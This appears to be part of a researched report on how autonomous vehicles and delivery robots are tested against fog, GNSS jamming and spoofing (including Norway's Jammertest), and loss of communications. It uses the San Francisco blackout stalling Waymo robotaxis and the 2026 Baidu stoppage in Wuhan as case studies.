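The length of a fog chamber also limits how fast a vehicle can be tested. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 28 metres, which fits within CARISSMA's 65 metres of fog. At 100 kilometres per hour, it needs about 83 metres. Most chamber tests avoid the problem by keeping the sensor still, so they leave out vibration, motion blur, and the water that collects on the front of a moving vehicle.

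Some test sites are outdoors to allow longer test distances. The Virginia Smart Roads can produce artificial weather along more than 200 metres of road, and *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) used them to photograph a car and a dummy pedestrian from 4 to 250 metres away in heavy artificial rain. Fog is harder to keep in place outdoors because a light wind carries it away.

Laboratories often keep surfaces dry during fog tests. In the 2026 study at up to 160 GHz, a fan and a heater kept droplets off the metal reflector so that the team could measure the effect of the fog alone. A delivery robot has to operate with both fog in the air and droplets on its sensors. In the snow tests by Northrop and colleagues, ice on the lens could block 99% of the lidar's data, far more than the snow in the air did.

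### Natural weather at Cardington

Britain's weather service, the Met Office, and its national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), instead tested sensors outdoors, where they could not control the weather. At Cardington in Bedfordshire, they pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets, surrounded them with instruments to measure the weather and recorded for about two years. Richard Dudley, who leads NPL's work on vehicle sensors, says the site is 250 metres long, more than four times the length of Sandia's chamber.

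The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) describes lidar measurements of three identical targets, at 16, 53 and 69 metres, on 20 October 2022. The day began with a downpour, continued with moderate rain and ended in fog. Although the weather was practically the same for all three targets, the echo from one could rise while another fell and the third stayed level. At about five in the afternoon, the echo dropped, probably because condensation had formed on the sensor, the targets or both as they cooled.

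The extinction formula can't produce that pattern, because it allows a greater loss at 69 metres than at 16 but never a gain. Small details of the viewing angle and of water on surfaces must have contributed, and a chamber test with clean panels and a heated lens would have removed them. A visibility limit such as "safe down to 100 metres" is therefore less exact than it sounds, because the same lidar in the same fog may do better or worse depending on whether its window has just cooled below the dew point.

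Cardington also has gaps. The sensors and targets don't move. The site can't show the effect of a wet road because the ground is grass, and its flat terrain rules out mountain rain and makes heavy snow unlikely. After about two years, the Met Office's *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather* (2024) reported a visible relationship between weather and sensor performance, but called for more study of other locations, road surfaces and moving vehicles.

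The two institutions doubt that any single testbed can characterise a sensor, so they propose using the same well-understood reference sensors at several sites, including those with artificial weather. If a reference lidar loses its target at the same visibility in a chamber as in natural fog at Cardington, developers have a reason to trust the chamber for similar lidars. If it doesn't, developers can use the difference to estimate how much to correct the chamber's results, at least for that type of sensor and target.

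## Testing against jammed and falsified satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, even on a clear day, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. In *Jammertest*, Tomas Levin, an engineer at the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, compares their strength to the light of a 60-watt bulb as far away as the moon. He runs the event of the same name, held every year on an Arctic island, where government agencies deliberately disrupt satellite signals so that companies can find out what happens to their equipment.

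### Why satellite signals are easy to disturb

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. A transmitter one kilometre away is 20,000 times closer than a satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives 400 million times stronger.

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance, and finds the position that fits all the distances. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for the error of its cheap clock as well as its three coordinates. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an error of 100 nanoseconds in one signal's arrival changes the measured distance by 30 metres.

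The format of civilian navigation signals is public, so anyone can build a receiver, but people can also imitate the signals. Most civilian signals carry nothing that proves where they came from.

### What a receiver experiences

Jamming drowns satellite signals in noise. On a phone, the blue dot on the map turns grey and disappears, according to *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, the European Space Agency's account of the 2026 event. An outright loss of signal like this is the easiest case for an autonomous system, because the software can react to the missing input.

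Many receivers don't simply stop working when jammed. In October 2018, three Norwegian agencies, including the road authority, jammed three receivers at low power near Trondheim. A car's built-in navigation unit reported a position 318 metres underground before it stopped working. Of the other two receivers, which were identical, the one on the car soon stopped, with little drift. The one on a building was partly shielded from the jammer, and its reported position moved more than 6,000 kilometres south. The Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023) describes similar behaviour in receivers that kept computing positions from damaged signals, with errors that could reach tens of kilometres. It is easy to mistake such errors for spoofing, in which someone sends false signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position or time.

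The effect of spoofing depends on whether the false signals line up with the real ones. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the event's organisers, explains that unaligned spoofing suddenly presents a receiver with different satellites from those it was tracking a moment earlier. In 2022, this had little effect on receivers that were still tracking the real signals. Aligned signals continue from the real ones with only a very slight shift. They deceived almost every receiver that lacked either well-integrated additional sensors or purpose-built protection.

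Many phones withstood unaligned spoofing as long as they could use assistance from mobile phone masts. With this assistance switched off, simple unaligned signals deceived them, and aligned signals deceived them immediately even with it on. A robot that relies on the same kind of assistance may therefore become easier to deceive when the phone network fails.

In meaconing, someone picks up genuine satellite signals at one place and re-broadcasts them at another. Every receiver in the area then computes the position of the antenna that picked them up, so two robots on different streets would both report that position. ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025) notes that this is harder to detect because the signals are authentic. A digital signature on the satellite's message doesn't help by itself, since the re-broadcast message still carries a valid one. A simpler check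 uses two antennas a known distance apart. If both give the same position, the signals aren't coming directly from the satellites.

Interference can do the most harm while it is starting or stopping. The Norwegian Communications Authority found that many protective measures in 2022 could handle jammed and unjammed conditions but not the change from one to the other. Weak jamming could be more dangerous than strong jamming because it prolonged the period before the protection took over.

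Some receivers recovered almost instantly afterwards, others took up to a few minutes, and some needed a restart. One receiver's readings falsely showed it rising slowly into the air after the spoofing ended, and it still hadn't regained normal reception several hours later. Some protected equipment rejected false signals at first, accepted them after long exposure, and then rejected the real ones when they returned.

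### From a bad position to a wrong movement

Anders Rødningsby of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) says in FFI's *Jamming* that satellite data is often a small part of a large system, and that losing it can make equipment behave in strange ways that are hard to predict. In the delivery robot, the problems start in the localization software.

If satellite positions stop arriving, the software continues by dead reckoning. If they jump by 500 metres, it can discard the jump because the wheel and inertial sensors show no such movement. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one is harder to catch, because each step is smaller than the errors the software normally tolerates. TechSpot, summarising a BBC report, describes a demonstration at Jammertest in 2024 in which a false signal grew stronger over about 40 minutes, and a map display showed the test site moving from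 its real position into the Norwegian Sea.

Once the software accepts a false position, the planner steers as if the vehicle were there. If that position is three metres to the left of the true one, the planner corrects to the right, perhaps off the kerb and into traffic.

Dead reckoning avoids this problem, but only for a while. The software adds up measured acceleration once to get speed and again to get distance. If the accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *a*, the speed error after *t* seconds is *at*, and the position error is

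½ *a* *t*²

An uncorrected acceleration error of one thousandth of gravity, or 0.0098 metres per second squared, produces a position error of ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres, after 60 seconds. After 120 seconds the position error is about 71 metres, because doubling the time quadruples it. Accelerometer readings don't separate gravity from the robot's own acceleration, so misjudging its tilt by 0.06 degrees is enough to cause an acceleration error of this size.

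A robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned line would have 14 seconds before drifting too far, and could travel 70 metres in that time at top speed. Counting wheel turns helps a lot because it measures distance directly, so the error grows with distance instead of with the square of time. Direction then becomes the main problem, since a heading error of one degree puts the robot 1.7 metres to one side after 100 metres. Matching lidar or camera data to a map can stop the drift altogether, but not in thick fog.

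One participant at Jammertest in 2022 measured this kind of drift on the road. With a jammer inside the vehicle, a navigation unit lost all satellite reception, and after about six minutes its position was wrong by 150 to 200 metres. The formula gives 636 metres for an error of one thousandth of gravity over the same time. The difference could be due to better sensors or to software that uses the fact that cars rarely slide sideways.

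### Whether to continue or stop

A robot that loses its satellite position halfway across a road might need another two seconds to reach the kerb. At the rate above, its position estimate would drift by 2 centimetres in that time, so it should finish crossing and then stop. A test that counts an immediate stop as a success would reward the robot for stopping in the road, which is more dangerous.

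Stopping works well for a ground robot once it is out of the way. Its wheel sensors show that it is stationary, so its position error stops growing and it can wait for the signal to return. A hovering drone cannot tell whether it is stationary unless a camera or another sensor can track the ground. Without one, any error in its estimated speed makes it drift sideways, and it drifts farther the longer it waits.

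These choices assume that the system detects the problem. An air-ambulance pilot quoted by ESA in 2025 considers spoofing worse than jamming, because the crew can't tell whether the aircraft or only the signal is moving. An autonomous system faces the same difficulty. It will keep stopping on ordinary streets if it treats every small disagreement as an attack, but tolerating larger disagreements lets the position error grow larger before the system reacts.

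### Three ways to stage signal denial

Testers can switch off the satellite input in software, feed disturbed signals to a receiver in a laboratory, or broadcast interference outdoors. The table separates the two laboratory methods because they test different parts of the machine.

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software switch | Dead reckoning, planning, fallback | Antenna, receiver, false positions, gradual onset |
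| Signals by cable | Receiver and the software after it | Antenna, real movement |
| Broadcast in a shielded room | Antenna, receiver and software | Driving or flying at realistic speeds |
| Live-sky test | The whole machine on the move | Exact repetition |

#### The Phoenix drone and the software switch

The software switch is cheap, and it tests only how well a system navigates without satellites. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026) used it in November 2026 with a simulated Phoenix, a small drone that takes off standing on its tail. The drone had to cover 2,385 metres near Boulder, Colorado, and land within 25 metres of its destination. It navigated with inertial, magnetic, air-pressure and airspeed sensors, plus a weather model's estimate of the wind.

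In three full-route runs on successive days, the drone landed 21.61, 7.27 and 31.62 metres from the destination. The third run therefore failed, although the drone's estimated distance from the destination was only 6.42 metres. At one point in that run, its estimated distance was half a metre when it was actually 24 metres away.

The software also kept checking its short-term predictions against its own estimates of the drone's motion. In the third run, the two agreed to within about 1.3 centimetres in 95% of checks, while the true position error exceeded 26 metres in parts of the flight. A fallback that relied on this check would probably never have triggered, because the prediction and the estimate shared the same error.

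After more than seven minutes of flight, the drone's estimated position was only 30 metres from its true position. An uncorrected accelerometer error of one thousandth of gravity would have produced a drift of about 970 metres. The airspeed sensor and compass limited the error, but the simulation also left out gyroscope drift, which a real drone would experience. The weather differed between the runs, so three landings are not enough to show why the last one was worse.

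Amiri states that the study did not test radio jamming or spoofing, and that no physical drone flew. Switching the input off removes it completely and at a known moment. Real interference may produce minutes of bad positions before the signal is lost, and the Norwegian tests found receivers especially unreliable during that period. Claims that a drone works in "GNSS-denied" conditions can rest on either kind of test, so it helps to know which one the developer ran.

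#### Cables and shielded rooms

In a laboratory, a signal generator can produce the signals that a receiver would pick up at a chosen place and time, with interference added. A cable carries them to the receiver, or an antenna broadcasts them inside a room whose walls block radio waves. As in a fog chamber, engineers can repeat the same test after every software change.

Movement is difficult to reproduce on a test bench. If a car stands still while artificial satellite signals describe a drive through town, its inertial sensors measure no motion. A system that compares the two will reject the signals because of a mismatch that would not exist on the road. Engineers can feed the system matching artificial motion data, but this data replaces the effects of real vibration and wheel slip.

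Testing a receiver by cable also bypasses its antenna. Some antennas protect a receiver by reducing reception from the direction of the interference, and FFI regards them as a promising defence. Testing them requires radio waves that arrive from real directions. Xavier Derambure, an ESA engineer, says that complex antennas and receivers need field tests as well as laboratory tests. The receiver maker u-blox also argues in *Jammertest 2026* that laboratory simulations have limits, though the piece advertises the company's presence at the event.

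#### Live-sky tests

A live-sky test broadcasts interference outdoors alongside the real satellite signals. The car or drone is actually moving, so all its sensors register the same motion, but the interference also reaches people who did not agree to a test.

For this reason, such broadcasts are almost always illegal. Experts quoted by GovExec (2024) say that the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body that coordinates radio use, prohibits transmitting false or misleading signals. In Norway, only the police and the armed forces may transmit interference, so a company has to test alongside one of them. The US Air Force runs its own live-sky event, NAVFEST, but TechSpot reports that American military tests share less information.

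### Jammertest

The first Jammertest took place in September 2021 in the Skibotn valley in northern Norway. Interference spreads outwards as it rises from the transmitter, and at the cruising height of airliners it would have reached Swedish and Finnish airspace. The organisers therefore had to keep the power below one watt, which limited what they could test.

In 2022 they moved to the village of Bleik on Andøya, about 300 kilometres inside the Arctic Circle. Steep mountains east of the village shield the mainland, and to the west there is only sea until Jan Mayen, about 1,000 kilometres away, so the organisers can use much more power there. Andøya also has an airport and, by September, plenty of empty tourist accommodation, and its residents are used to rocket launches and military restrictions.

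Four areas allow different kinds of test:

- The main area has high-power jamming, meaconing and the most precise spoofing.
- A second area has small jammers of the kind that people buy illegally online, placed on the ground or carried by drones.
- A third is for motorcades, with interference from inside or outside the column of vehicles.
- At the airport, helicopters, aeroplanes and fixed-wing drones fly instrument approaches while the organisers jam their receivers.

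For road vehicles, Levin values a bumpy 7-kilometre stretch of road that has sharp turns and passes in and out of the jammed area. It tests how well a car can navigate on its inertial sensors each time it loses reception, and how quickly its receiver recovers each time it leaves the jammed area.

The organisers publish a catalogue of possible tests and a schedule of when and where they will run the ones they have chosen. After the event, they release a log that includes every departure from the plan, so a company that finds a strange jump in its data can look up what the transmitters were doing at that second. During the week, a local FM radio station announces the start and end of each test. Participants get ground truth from the national mapping authority, which supplies accurate reference positions, and the Norwegian Metrology Service, which distributes reference time.

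Attacks start simple on Monday and become more advanced by Thursday, leaving Friday for repeats. The organisers ran 247 tests in 2023 but fewer in 2024 because participants had asked for longer tests and longer breaks for their equipment to recover.

Attendance has grown quickly. RNT Foundation's *World's Largest Jammer Test Held in Norway* (2022) reports over 100 participants, and *Making a Good Thing Better* reports more than 200 from 19 countries in 2023. The organisers admitted 237 of more than 300 applicants in 2024. ESA counted 360 participants from 120 organisations in more than 20 countries in 2025.

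Jammertest is partly a red-team exercise. FFI researchers, who describe themselves as the "bad guys", transmit the interference, and FFI's *The invisible war* says they tailor signals to the equipment participants bring. Levin told ESA that the goal is for "every receiver" to be "knocked out at some point during the campaign". The failure rate therefore doesn't show how often receivers would fail on ordinary streets, but participants can return the following year and test a repair against the same attack.

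### What participants found

Many modern receivers use GPS, Galileo and other systems together, but in 2022 an attack on GPS alone could still defeat some of them, which a buyer might not expect from the specification. Some gave GPS much more weight than the other systems, so false GPS signals alone could deceive them. Others could not use the other systems unless they were also receiving at least one GPS satellite. In some cases the cause was a default setting that users could change.

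Precision equipment was sometimes more sensitive to interference than cheap receivers, which may keep working with a less accurate position. A sidewalk robot that uses centimetre-accurate positioning could therefore lose its position before a nearby pedestrian's phone does.

At least one drone maker changed its product after the event. Teledyne FLIR said its 2022 tests led directly to new software for its Black Hornet 3, a drone Ukraine was using in the war. The company said the software improved performance when satellite signals were missing or false, but the Norwegian report includes no measurements that would let others check this.

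The 2026 edition ran from 14 to 18 September. Its main published result so far concerns authentication. Since 2025, Galileo, the European satellite system, has let receivers check that a navigation message came from its satellites. That check doesn't cover the signal's travel time, which a receiver also needs. A planned second service encrypts the signal used to measure that time.

On 16 September, five Galileo satellites broadcast the new signal for two hours. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports that receivers at Andøya and in ESA's laboratory in the Netherlands computed their positions from it. The announcement doesn't give the accuracy of those positions or the number of false signals that the receivers rejected. The service still has to be validated in 2027, and it can't prevent jamming, which stops receivers from receiving the signal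 at all.

### Norwegian tests of road vehicles

In the Skibotn valley in September 2021, the organisers exposed three vehicles to jamming and GPS spoofing over two days. Both attacks worked on all three, though some were harder to affect. Only one vehicle warned its driver that satellite navigation was lost or unreliable.

Three vehicles are far too few to estimate how many cars on the road would give a warning. With one of the three giving a warning, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The result is still useful because the interference was weak and the other two vehicles gave no warning. In a car with a driver, a missed warning means the map shows the wrong position and perhaps the wrong speed limit, since speed-assistance systems may look up limits by position. In a driverless vehicle, detecting the interference would have to trigger the fallback.

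Around 20 cars took part in the driving tests at Andøya the following year. While cars were parked on flat ground by the village, their map displays showed them driving around the nearby mountain peaks. When the cars set off, the displays jerked as the navigation system tried to correct itself, and some then returned to the false route.

One participant compared two generations of a navigation unit from the same manufacturer, both of which combined a satellite receiver with inertial sensors. Under unaligned spoofing, the newer unit kept reporting its true position, while the older one made very large errors and then followed the false track. Aligned spoofing deceived both units while the vehicle was parked, but barely affected the newer unit while the vehicle was moving.

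This is probably because an accelerometer reads the same whether a vehicle is standing still or moving at a steady speed, so it offers little evidence that a smooth change in the satellite position is false. When the vehicle turns or brakes, the software can compare the accelerometer's readings with the movement that the satellite signal reports. A delivery robot spends much of its day waiting outside restaurants, so testers should attack it while it waits as well as while it moves. Measurements of wheel rotation could show that the robot is standing still, but only if the software uses them.

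A jammer's position also made a large difference. A Norwegian study of road tolling used the 2022 results and found that a jammer on board blocked satellite reception for the tolling units evaluated, but one in the vehicle directly in front or behind did not. A jammer in an oncoming vehicle usually disturbed reception for only a few seconds. With an accelerometer error of one thousandth of gravity, five seconds of dead reckoning adds 12 centimetres of position error, so a jammer in a passing truck should be harmless if the receiver recovers promptly.

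### What an island test leaves out

Andøya has roads, varied terrain and a village, but no long streets between tall buildings. Buildings block some satellites and reflect the signals of others, so a receiver in a city centre may have fewer good signals and larger errors even before interference begins. A detector that works well at Bleik might mistake those ordinary errors for an attack. But tall buildings may also shelter a receiver from a jammer around the corner.

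Because of the legal restrictions, a developer who finds a fault at Andøya in September can repair it within weeks but may have to wait a year to repeat the live-sky test. Participants also share the same transmissions, which follow a published timetable, so crews know when an attack will start. A supervisor watching a fleet of robots would have to recognise an attack without warning.

Nobody can say how robust the equipment at Jammertest is overall, because participants don't have to publish what went wrong. The organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses, and some defence companies in 2022 could not share their results. The organisers do encourage openness, and at an evening session in 2024 participants shared 102 slides of experiences and lessons. But a company has more reason to report an attack that its product survived than one that disabled it, so the public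 record probably makes equipment look better than it is.

### Unplanned evidence from Haifa

In the Israeli port city of Haifa, military systems jam and spoof GPS as a defence, which also disrupts it for everyone else. GPS World's *Testing for Efficient Transportation in War Zones* describes a drive from south of the city towards its centre with three leading smartphones and an experimental receiver on the dashboard. All four devices showed the right position at first. Inside the affected area, the three phones and a smartwatch showed the car in Beirut, more than 100 kilometres away. The experimental receiver, which uses a newer GPS signal called L5, stayed accurate to within a metre.

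The company behind that receiver, oneNav, ran the test. It argues that the newer signal is much harder to imitate, which may well be true. But nobody published a log of what the military was transmitting. If the interference covered only the older signal, the L5 receiver would have stayed accurate because nothing was interfering with its signal. Participants at Andøya could check this in the transmission log.

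The effects on the phones are easier to interpret because any driver in the city could encounter them. Buses reported false positions, so passengers could no longer see when the next one would arrive. Shopkeepers began to stock paper maps again. A company that cleans skyscraper windows with drones had trouble operating them because their navigation systems placed them in another country.

The phones displayed the false position even though a simple comparison with the car's last known position and speed would have exposed it, since no car can travel from Haifa to Beirut in a few seconds. A delivery robot with that check could reject the jump and continue by dead reckoning. However, dead reckoning alone remains useful for only a minute or two, and a drive across an affected city can last much longer.

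## Losing communications, remote help and city infrastructure

A robot that loses satellite positioning can still request help from a person, provided the mobile network works and someone responds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left driverless taxis stopped at junctions, waiting for a response. Each taxi could cross a junction with failed traffic lights on its own or with brief help, but too many requested help at once.

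### Six links that can fail

Autonomous systems may depend on six kinds of link, though few use all of them.

| Link | When it is slow | When it is intermittent | When it is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (a person steers) | The machine turns and brakes late | It continues on the last command it received | It must stop by itself |
| Video to a supervisor | The supervisor sees a scene that has already changed | The picture freezes, perhaps unnoticed | The supervisor cannot judge whether it is safe to move |
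| Remote assistance (a person answers questions) | The vehicle waits, perhaps in a traffic lane | An answer arrives after the scene has changed | The vehicle must decide alone or stop |
| Map and fleet services | News of road closures arrives late | Vehicles in one fleet use different maps | The operator cannot assign jobs or recall the fleet |
| Other robots | Robots act on each other's old positions | One robot receives messages but its own get lost | Each robot treats the others as ordinary obstacles |
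| Traffic signals | Signal timings sent by radio lag behind the lamps | Lamps flicker or work in only one direction | Vehicles must negotiate a dark junction |

Direct remote control tolerates the least delay. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver with that much delay brakes 3.5 metres late. Designers commonly add a timer that stops the machine if no command arrives for a set period, such as one second. But if an intermittent link lets one command through every 0.9 seconds, the timer keeps restarting and the machine never stops, even though the person steering has almost no control. A test that only cuts the link completely would miss this fault.

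Video can fall further behind when a robot produces it faster than the network can carry it. If a robot produces 2 megabits of video per second and the network carries only half a megabit per second, each second of video takes four seconds to send. After 10 seconds, the supervisor is watching a scene 7.5 seconds old, unless the robot lowers the picture quality or discards old frames. Testers can cap the bandwidth, move a dummy into the robot's path and record whether the supervisor notices that the picture is out of date.

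With remote assistance, the software keeps driving and a person only advises it. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a secondary account in Italian, reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants in the United States and the Philippines, with average link delays of about 150 milliseconds for the American staff and 250 for those abroad. These delays hardly matter once a car has stopped. The wait for a free assistant and the quality of the answer matter far more. The same account cites a case, reported by US accident investigators, in which an assistant told a robotaxi to drive past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

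A correct answer from a remote operator can also be out of date by the time it reaches the car. If permission to cross arrives 20 seconds late, someone may have stepped into the road. Testers can delay an approval by 20 seconds, move a dummy into the car's path and check that the car scans the road again before acting on the approval.

A car can drive for some time without map and fleet services because it stores its map. Testers also need to check what happens when service returns, since hundreds of vehicles may reconnect and download updates at once. When testing links between robots, they need to block one direction at a time. Two delivery robots on a narrow sidewalk may agree by radio on which gives way, and if only one receives the other's messages, both may wait.

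A traffic light failure is the easiest of the six to stage. Staff on a closed course can cut the power to every lamp or only to those facing one street. They can also have an actor in police uniform direct traffic by hand in the junction, as officers did during the San Francisco blackout.

### Staging a bad connection

The most repeatable way to disturb a data link is with a network emulator, a computer placed between the machine's modem and the operator's servers. It can delay data, cap the bandwidth or drop some of the packets.

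An average loss rate is a poor description of a communications-loss test because it doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. Suppose a remote driver sends 20 commands a second. If the emulator drops 5% of them at random, about one command a second is lost, and the next usually arrives 50 milliseconds later. Losing every command for three seconds in each minute is also a 5% loss, but a delivery robot at its top speed of 5 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

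Testing in places that block phone signals, such as tunnels and underground car parks, covers the machine's antenna and how quickly its modem reconnects at the exit. These places usually block satellite navigation too, so a failure there could come from losing either signal. On a closed course with its own phone mast, engineers can switch off the mast without affecting satellite reception. They can't jam a public phone network, because bystanders could lose the ability to make emergency calls.

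Testers can easily overlook the case where a car's connection works but nobody answers its request for help. The modem has full signal and the request reaches the operator's servers, but it then waits in a queue. Engineers can simulate this wait for one car, but only if they already suspect that it could last many minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began on a Saturday afternoon with a fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. According to Smart Cities Dive, PG&E said the outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark.

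Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for a reply before proceeding. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reports that it detected the first dark signals at noon that day and that its cars crossed them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, it began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power.

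At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. The assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a response. Waymo gives no reason for the timing, but sunset was shortly before five, and darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

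Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the 1,593 stops. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, which is consistent with the 63 manual retrievals counted by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure matches the number of stops in Waymo's filing, not the number of cars.

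Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, emphasises that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That count would presumably include a car that waited ten minutes for an answer before crossing. It is good evidence that the cars could get through dark junctions, but it doesn't measure how long they held up the traffic behind them.

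At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency crews moved at least two of the cars themselves. City staff also had trouble reaching the company, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

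Waymo says it paused the service as the outage persisted and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called the company's chief executive after hearing that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. He says the company complied.

A test with one car at one junction where the traffic lights were out would have found nothing wrong, however often it was repeated. The car would have stopped, requested confirmation, received it promptly from an assistant with little else to do, and crossed. Waymo says its confirmation procedure worked well during smaller real outages.

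### How a backlog grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet normally sends 400 requests for help an hour and its assistants can answer 600. A blackout raises requests to 1,600 an hour. The assistants still answer 600, so the backlog grows by 1,000 an hour. If they answer in order of arrival, each new request has to wait while they clear the backlog ahead of it at 600 requests an hour.

| Time since requests rose | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
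|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 | 25 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 917 | 92 minutes |

Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the invented example, even if requests then fell back to 400 an hour, the assistants could answer only 200 more an hour than they received, so clearing the backlog would take more than four and a half hours.

A real backlog would level off sooner because a car that is already waiting doesn't normally send another request. With 829 cars and one open request each, the backlog couldn't exceed 829. The example reaches that number after about 50 minutes, when every car in the area would be stopped.

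An overload also gets worse if confusing junctions make each answer take longer. With answers taking 50% longer, capacity drops from 600 to 400 an hour and the backlog grows by 1,200. Recalling the fleet can add requests too, since cars have to cross more dark junctions on their way to the depot. Parking them nearby avoids this, and Waymo says it told its cars to pull over first and then brought them back in waves.

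Cutting requests by two thirds, to 533 an hour, would prevent a backlog, whereas doubling the staff to answer 1,200 an hour would still leave 400 requests an hour unanswered. Waymo's software changes mostly aim to reduce requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they make fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can step in sooner.

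With fewer confirmations, people also have fewer chances to correct a car that has misread a junction. Waymo introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Whether it is right to relax them depends on how many mistakes the assistants were catching, which Waymo does not report in its blog post or its filing.

### What critics and regulators made of it

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

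*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis Smith published on a Stanford University site shortly after the blackout, considers three possible causes. The power cut might have taken down the wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the remote assistants recommended, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many for its staff to handle. Experts quoted by Axios suspected lost mobile service. Waymo's accounts describe a backlog and mention no lost connection, so the evidence favours overload, though that evidence comes from Waymo itself.

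Smith warns that bad queue management can make delays grow well beyond those a staff shortage would cause. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car in front is 300th in the queue, answering the car behind it won't get it moving, so the assistants need to know which cars are blocking others.

The analysis also questions whether waiting in the road counts as a fallback. Under SAE's classification, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane until someone answers, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs in level 3. The analysis proposes a minimum standard for what qualifies as a minimal risk condition. This is persuasive because, without such a standard, a developer could count every stalled Waymo as a successful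 fallback.

Regulators spent the first weeks of 2026 trying to find out what had happened during the blackout. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative would not give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge at the commission called for written answers, and on 30 January Waymo released its figures voluntarily. In the same filing, it argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address.

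San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March. Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or its ratio of cars to remote operators. The supervisors asked the company and city agencies to develop joint emergency plans with the transportation authority, using a federal grant.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) quotes a preliminary police finding of a "system malfunction". Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides.

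In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app kept showing the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

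The cause remains disputed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's servers than suffered a driving software failure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, presents the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a programmed stop in the lane, but names no official source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, instead reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers ordered moving cars to stop on the spot to collect data. Carscoops attributes that version to an unnamed source. By early September, Baidu's cars had returned to some outlying districts, but the company had still not disclosed the cause, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

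The two explanations require different tests. If the link broke, testers could have exposed the fault by cutting the connection to a single car. If engineers sent a stop command, the link worked and every car carried out the command. To find that fault, testers would have to send a mistaken stop command from the operator's own control system and check whether a car on an elevated road stops immediately or first looks for a safer place.

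Chinese authorities ordered inspections of road tests and, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), suspended new robotaxi licences. Under the final draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, automated driving may use remote assistance but should not depend on it (王, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, 2026). If communication becomes unstable or assistance fails, the car must respond on its own, for example with a safe stop. How much this would have helped in Wuhan depends on whether a stop in the middle lane counts as safe.

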